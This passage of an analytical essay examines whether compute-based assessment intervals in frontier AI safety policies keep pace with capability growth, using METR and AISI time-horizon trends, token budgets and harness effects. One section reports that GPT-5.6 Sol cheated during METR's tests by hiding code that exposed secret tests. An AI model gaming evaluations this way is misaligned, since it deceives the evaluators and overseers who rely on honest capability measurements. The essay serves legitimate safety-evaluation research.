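| 4x, at 35x a year | 1.7x | 2.1x | 3.0x |
| 6x, at 35x a year | 1.9x | 2.7x | 4.2x |
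| 2x, at 11.8x a year | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.2x |
| 4x, at 11.8x a year | 2.1x | 3.0x | 5.0x |
| 6x, at 11.8x a year | 2.6x | 4.1x | 8.0x |

If effective compute grows 35x a year and the horizon follows its trend since 2023, the horizon grows roughly with the square root of effective compute. On these figures, the gain per interval depends more on whether effective compute includes post-training than on whether the interval is 4x or 6x. At every doubling time, a fourfold interval that excludes post-training allows a larger gain than a sixfold interval that includes it.

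On the fitted curve, when the horizon grows by a factor g, the odds of success on tasks of a given length are multiplied by g^β. With β at 0.6, a fourfold interval at 35x a year raises a model's success rate on tasks of that length from 50% to between 57% and 66%, and a sixfold interval raises it to between 60% and 70%. The 8x gain, the worst case in the table, raises it to 78%. None of these looks like a jump from safe to dangerous. Only the 8x case increases the odds by more than the rise from 38% to 64% on Anthropic's coding evaluation between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the slope on that evaluation may have been steeper than on METR's tasks.

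A better test of an interval is whether it would place an assessment inside a range the developer cares about. As an early checkpoint for autonomy, Anthropic's 2025 policy used the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If the 50% horizon stands in for that ability, the range spans a factor of 4. The earlier formula for SaferAI's example, log w / log r, applies here, with the gain in horizon per interval as r.

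| Interval and yearly growth in effective compute | Gain in horizon, 89-day doubling | Chance of no test between 2 and 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4x, at 35x a year | 3.0x | None |
| 6x, at 35x a year | 4.2x | 4% |
| 4x, at 11.8x a year | 5.0x | 14% |
| 6x, at 11.8x a year | 8.0x | 33% |

With the slower doubling times, a miss is possible only for the 6x interval at 11.8x a year under the 131-day trend, where the chance is about 1%. In practice, two of Anthropic's models fell in the range. On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes.

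Anthropic's time limits also capped the gain per interval. At the fastest doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.0 in three months and 4.2 in six. The original three-month limit would therefore have been tighter on average than the fourfold trigger. After Anthropic extended the limit to six months in 2024, the fourfold trigger was tighter if effective compute included post-training, but the six-month limit was slightly tighter if it didn't.

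### How far to trust the doubling times

METR's horizons for individual models are very uncertain. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. But the gain per interval depends on how fast horizons grow, and an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's result depends on its human completion times. METR treats these times as exact, although some come from only one or two people and others are estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If effective compute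 grows 35x a year, a doubling time 10% shorter than 131 days raises the gain over a fourfold interval only from 2.1x to 2.3x.

Errors that affect only recent models matter more. METR's analysis suggests that it has probably overestimated the length of many of its longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Using one method, METR estimated that this overstates the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The effect on a long trend is modest. At 89 days per doubling, two years contain a little over eight doublings. Removing 30% from the final horizon takes away about half a doubling, which would raise the doubling time to about 95 days.

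ErnestScribbler identified a potentially larger bias that outsiders lack the data to check. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the human completion times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks. This would understate the abilities of recent models, which are the ones that solve the hard tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

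The choice of tasks makes the largest known difference. When METR enlarged its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For a fourfold interval at 35x a year, this raises the gain from 1.8x to 2.1x. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the gain from 2.5x to 3.0x. Adding a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had less effect. It reduced the doubling time since 2023 from 131 to about 123 days, according to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, which would raise the gain from 2.1x to 2.2x.

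The trend becomes hard to measure in 2026. METR's set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed just five of those under timed conditions. According to the tracker, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new evaluations from METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

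### Cyber attacks and general benchmarks

AISI estimates a similar horizon for cyber tasks alone. This measure is closer to a capability threshold than METR's, which covers a mixture of mostly harmless work. AISI first estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

| Interval and yearly growth in effective compute | Cyber horizon, 8-month doubling | Cyber horizon, 4.7-month doubling |
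|---|---|---|
| 4x, at 35x a year | 1.5x | 2.0x |
| 6x, at 35x a year | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| 4x, at 11.8x a year | 1.8x | 2.7x |
| 6x, at 11.8x a year | 2.1x | 3.6x |

These gains are slightly smaller than those from METR's trend since 2023, so the cyber series is not evidence that capability on dangerous tasks improves unusually fast on average. The models above the trend are more worrying. A developer relying on the 8-month estimate would have expected a 1.5x gain from a fourfold interval, whereas the 4.7-month estimate implied 2.0x, and the newest models did better than that. Progress on a single task can also depart far from the average, as when models went from no success to complete success on AISI's Zero Energy network.

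Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. If effective compute grows 35x a year, a fourfold interval adds 5 to 6 points and a sixfold interval adds 7 to 8. If it grows 11.8x a year, the gains are about 8 points and 10 to 11 points. A fourfold interval therefore covers a quarter to two-fifths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and a sixfold interval covers a third to just over half.

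OpenAI treated GPT-5 as a high biological risk, while Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet after it stayed below every alert threshold. At the index's average pace, a developer would have tested at least once between those two models' capability levels under any of the three rules, and usually two or three times under a fourfold rule. However, an average over general benchmarks can't show whether the tests would have found biological ability growing gradually.

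### Evidence from real research work

All of these series rely on tasks that a computer can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay by Ramez Naam, argues that such tasks exaggerate both how capable models are and how fast they improve, because real work is messier. Naam's main evidence is internal OpenAI data, in which the length of research tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

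OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers a longer period. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can use METR's curve to estimate a rough horizon from these rates by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a gain of 2.6x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of five months.

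So Naam is right about the level, since a horizon of about two hours is far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The growth rates differ less. If the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubles every five months and effective compute grows 35x a year, a fourfold increase in effective compute multiplies that horizon by 1.9, close to the 2.1 from METR's trend since 2023.

The same rough fit explains why Naam sees so little growth. It puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, a gain of only 1.3x. Agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly better at reliably finishing short ones. These 80% figures are shaky because they come from extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. If the pattern is real, the gain per interval depends heavily on how reliable a model must be to be dangerous. Someone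 who can attempt a cyber attack fifty times with little risk of being caught needs to succeed only occasionally, so the faster 50% trend, or perhaps one at an even lower success rate, is more relevant to them.

Models may improve more slowly at some kinds of work, whatever success rate is required. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If a dangerous project depends on skills that improve more slowly, the tables above overstate how much an interval adds to it.

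### When the growth rate itself changes

The estimate of 35x a year ends in May 2024, while METR's faster trends cover later years. The 196-day doubling time fits Anthropic's period best, so the most consistent results are gains of 1.7x for a fourfold interval and 1.9x for a sixfold one. The larger gains depend on the assumption that horizons grew faster after 2023 while effective compute kept growing at the same rate.

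Some of the increase in gain per interval is probably real, unless post-training has contributed much more than 3x a year. Growth in effective compute may have sped up too, but for a fourfold interval to bring the same 1.7x gain when horizons double every 89 days, effective compute would have to grow by about 2,700x a year. That is far more than anyone estimated for 2024 or 2025, and more than twice the rate that Anthropic called a dramatic acceleration. Growth in effective compute may also be slower than 35x a year. At the 9x a year in Anthropic's 2026 illustration, the trend since 2023 gives a gain of 3.4x per fourfold interval instead of 2.1x.

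The most recent evidence is METR's review, from August to October 2026, of Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

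The effect on an interval depends on whether its measure counts these improvements. If it does, a fourfold step takes half as long and brings the same gain as before, which is the advantage of counting in effective compute instead of months. If the improvements come from post-training and the measure covers only pretraining, the step takes as long as before but the model improves twice as fast. The gain of 3.0x per interval implied by the trend since 2023 (11.8x a year) would then become almost 9x. A time limit would also allow more progress per interval in either case, since six months now contains about as much progress as a year did before.

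Outsiders have few ways to check the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x if other companies' models are included. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

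Faster growth also uses up more of the safety buffer during testing. At 35x a year, effective compute grows 1.3x in a month. A model that had just completed a fourfold interval would be 5.4x above the start of that interval after a month-long assessment, which is within Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. At 1,000x a year, a fourfold interval lasts 2.4 months and effective compute grows 1.8x during a month of testing, so the model would finish at 7.1x, above the buffer. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

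### Jumps within a steady trend

An average gain of 2x or 3x per interval is a poor guide to the largest gain a developer should expect. METR's estimates for a few of Anthropic's models give some idea of the variation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4, released about 12 weeks later, had one of 101 minutes. This 1.7x gain is close to the 1.6x that the trend since 2023 would predict for 12 weeks. Yet Anthropic could no longer rule out a biological capability threshold for Opus 4, as it could for Sonnet 3.7. A typical gain can take a model past a threshold if the earlier model was already near it.

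From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, the time horizon on METR's older tasks grew 1.3x, which is about average for the 11 weeks between them and consistent with Anthropic's label of "below 4x" in effective compute. Opus 4.6 arrived about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 with a horizon 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, while the trend since 2023 predicts 1.5x for ten weeks. The gain is a range because METR corrected a modelling mistake in March that had inflated recent horizons by varying amounts.

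That excess may come from a few tasks. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over 7, which shrinks the gain over Opus 4.5 to between 1.3x and 1.7x. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high RE-Bench scores were genuine.

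On those tasks, the change between the two models was abrupt.

| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Finding a formula that fits data, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| Solving programming contests in Rust by directing another model | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting results from small scaling experiments | 25% | 86% |
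| Repairing a damaged model | 50% | 100% |

METR's tracker shows the same unevenness across the whole set. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average of 50% can therefore consist mostly of tasks that the model always completes or always fails, and a modest rise in the average can mean that several tasks moved from the second group to the first. A capability threshold that depends on one such task can go from unreachable to reliable within a single interval, even though the trend predicts a rise in average success from 50% to 66%.

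Progress can also look more abrupt from public models alone than it was inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public record alone could suggest steady progress with one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. After METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, the data no longer fit that pattern, and the whole trend was steeper. An assessment interval therefore has to cover internal models too, and trends that outsiders compile from public releases would show the gains made during that interval only months later.

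### Pretraining loss as a check on the conversion

The conversion assumes that effective compute grew fairly steadily while horizons did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since released data that tests this for the company's own models. The data measures pretraining loss, one of the quantities Anthropic suggested in 2023 for calculating effective compute. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

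At 11.8x a year, pretraining should have multiplied effective compute by nearly 900 over that period. The loss data suggests that the released models, apart from GPT-4.5, got very little of that increase. Meanwhile, by METR's estimates, the time horizon grew roughly a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 (perhaps a fifth less after the March correction). If OpenAI had measured effective compute by loss and compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-4, even a twofold trigger might not have required a test.

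Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and the graph may not fully correct for that. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI scaling, worried that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models on little text. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the result. He thought OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 had come almost entirely from post-training and teaching models to reason.

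Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz calls the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 a huge leap. A loss-based trigger could therefore have failed to fire during most of a hundredfold growth in time horizon, then fired repeatedly in 2026. For most of those years, each fourfold increase in loss-based effective compute would have corresponded to a far larger gain in horizon than the 5.0x in the fastest row for a fourfold interval, because OpenAI's released models barely changed on that measure.

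## Repeated tests of the same model under different conditions

Anyone who compares two models on one test assumes that the difference in score comes from the models. Testers can check this by keeping the model fixed and changing the test conditions. Effective compute then stays the same, so no assessment interval would require a new assessment. If the score still changes as much as it does between generations, an interval addresses only part of the danger, because a model may already be more capable than its last assessment showed.

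### Larger budgets for the same model

Testers usually stop a model once it has read and written a set total number of tokens during an attempt. AISI normally capped its short cyber challenges at 2.5 million tokens, but in 2026 it also tried 50 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the higher cap raised the 80% time horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one other recent model, the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

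The frontier gain is sevenfold, with no change in the models. By the earlier conversion, a sixfold assessment interval multiplies the cyber horizon by at most 3.6. The 14-hour figure is probably rough, because the longest challenge in the set took people 12 hours when AISI described it in May. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quoted AISI as saying that, without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. But even if the true figure were 8 hours, the larger budget would have raised the horizon by more than a sixfold interval does.

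Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded none of Claude Mythos Preview's complete attacks.

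Real attackers could afford the 50-million-token budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, reported that an attempt with that cap cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. AISI gave a hypothetical example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which would multiply its odds of success by about 8. On Anthropic's coding evaluation, the odds rose by a factor of only 2.9 from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

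*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work beyond cyber attacks to five other benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when a run grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier steps. The last column below shows each average gain divided by the number of budget doublings.

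| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software problems | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
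| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | almost none |

The small total gain on Terminal-Bench understates the effect of a larger budget, because testers already used a large one and the researchers raised it by only about a third. Per doubling of the budget, Terminal-Bench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. HealthBench, by contrast, did not respond to running time. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and help little where feedback is weak. Hacking is well suited to such checks. None of the seven tests in the study concerned biological weapons, where laboratory feedback may take days, so the cyber results may not apply there.

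*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a limit to these gains, with ten leading models all reaching a plateau as their runs grew longer. The two findings are compatible because that study excluded methods that compress a model's history, while AISI relied on such a method to keep long runs going. A tester who sees a plateau should therefore first check whether the model is losing track of its earlier work.

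### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can affect a model's measured performance as much as the budget does. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. For instance, it hid code in some intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

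| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. On its trend since 2023, a rise from 11.3 to 71 hours would take almost a year, and a rise from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 20 months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure would make the model a far larger advance than any METR had measured between two releases.

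Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The highest figure, which counts cheating as success, arguably deserves weight in cyber assessments, because extracting hidden source code from a test environment is itself a kind of hacking. However, it is weak evidence of the model's ability to do the research or programming the task was meant to test.

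Based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, METR believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement seems reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a developer could change the score by rewriting the instructions.

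### The software around the model

The clearest recent example of software changing a model's result comes from a test of reasoning rather than dangerous capability. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and it scores models partly by how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model with different software, 62.7% and 99.9%.

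ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, used its standard set-up for the lower score. In that set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. For the higher score, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long games. This run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so a larger budget cannot explain the higher score. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this was 34 points above its best score in the first.

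OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

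Specialised software does not always help. In February 2026, METR (2026) compared its own simple agent software with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their models. Neither product gave a longer time horizon than METR's software, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from removing a specific handicap, and other tests may not contain one as large.

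### Gains as multiples of training compute

Researchers can express gains like these in the same unit as an assessment interval. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called the unit compute-equivalent gain. They estimated how much more training compute would raise a model's score as much as an added technique did. They used other researchers' published results, so many of their figures are lower bounds.

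| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20x on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9x on many tests | 10x |
| An agent that searches for solutions and learns from mistakes | Over 10x on short programs | About 80x |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26x on a maths test | 200x |

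Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If one such technique appeared between two assessments, Anthropic's fourfold step would become at least twentyfold, which exceeds the sixfold buffer. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer for this reason.

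These gains are often narrow, though. One method of fine-tuning on human preferences was equivalent to more than 3,900x as much compute for following instructions, but gave no improvement on many language tests. This may explain why Anthropic estimated the gain from all post-training at only 3x a year when single techniques scored far higher. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o and estimated that the later switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about 10x as much compute on maths and science questions. None of these figures comes from a test of dangerous capability.

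AISI's cyber results allow a rough conversion to effective compute. A sevenfold rise in the time horizon is 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months on AISI's trend of one doubling every 4.7 months. Thirteen months of progress corresponds to about 50x more effective compute if effective compute grows 35x a year, or about 15x if it grows 11.8x a year, a rate that excludes post-training. The newest models have improved faster than AISI's trend, which makes these multiples smaller. If the doubling time were half as long, they would be about 7x and 4x.

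By this estimate, raising the token cap twentyfold is equivalent to at least one fourfold increase in effective compute, and possibly several. Suppose a developer tests with the smaller budget, sets its alert sixfold below the capability threshold, and finds a model just under the alert. If the smaller budget misses ability equivalent to a 15x increase in effective compute, the model is already about 2.5x beyond the threshold. This assumes the developer defined the threshold by what an attacker could do with the larger budget, which seems right when an attempt costs about $10.

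### When the error cancels

Comparisons between models should be more reliable than individual scores. If a small budget halves every model's time horizon, the ratio between any two models stays the same. ITPro reported that AISI kept the 2.5-million cap in its main series for this reason.

AISI's figures partly support this. The frontier horizon was three times that of the model with a 40-minute horizon under the small cap, and 3.5 times under the large cap. The ratio changed little even though both horizons grew at least sixfold. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found almost no tendency for newer models to gain more from extra tokens on Humanity's Last Exam.

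On the cyber challenges, however, newer models gained more from a larger token budget. Across ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, the rank correlation between release date and this gain was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that difference to AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, which was fitted over a slightly longer period, would give 2.9 months.

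| Interval and yearly growth in effective compute | Cyber horizon, 2.5 million tokens | Cyber horizon, 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4x, at 35x a year | 2.0x | 3.0x |
| 6x, at 35x a year | 2.4x | 4.2x |
| 4x, at 11.8x a year | 2.7x | 4.9x |
| 6x, at 11.8x a year | 3.6x | 7.8x |

The error grows with the time between the models' releases. On these trends, two frontier models released three months apart would differ by 1.6x with the small budget and 2.0x with the large one. For models released a year apart, the differences would be 5.9x and 17x. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor would see a modest discrepancy each time and could miss how large it becomes over several releases.

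Other testing choices favour older models, such as splitting a fixed budget across ten short attempts and counting a success if any of them works. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain less from this on all five of their main tests. On two of those tests, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. A tester who used short attempts would therefore see a smaller gap between generations than one who let each model work for longer.

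Scoring every model by the same rule doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than earlier models, so counting cheating as failure probably lowered its time horizon more than theirs. On ARC-AGI-3, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. But Astra got that score with better software, while Sol's came from the standard set-up, in which Astra led by only 55 points. The gap may be larger than 55 points when both models use the better software. If it had tripled Sol's score, as it nearly did on the public games, Astra would have led by about 77 points.

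An error that affects every model equally cancels out when a developer compares models, but not when it checks whether a model has reached an alert threshold, because that depends on the model's actual level of ability. AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks. On the cyber challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.
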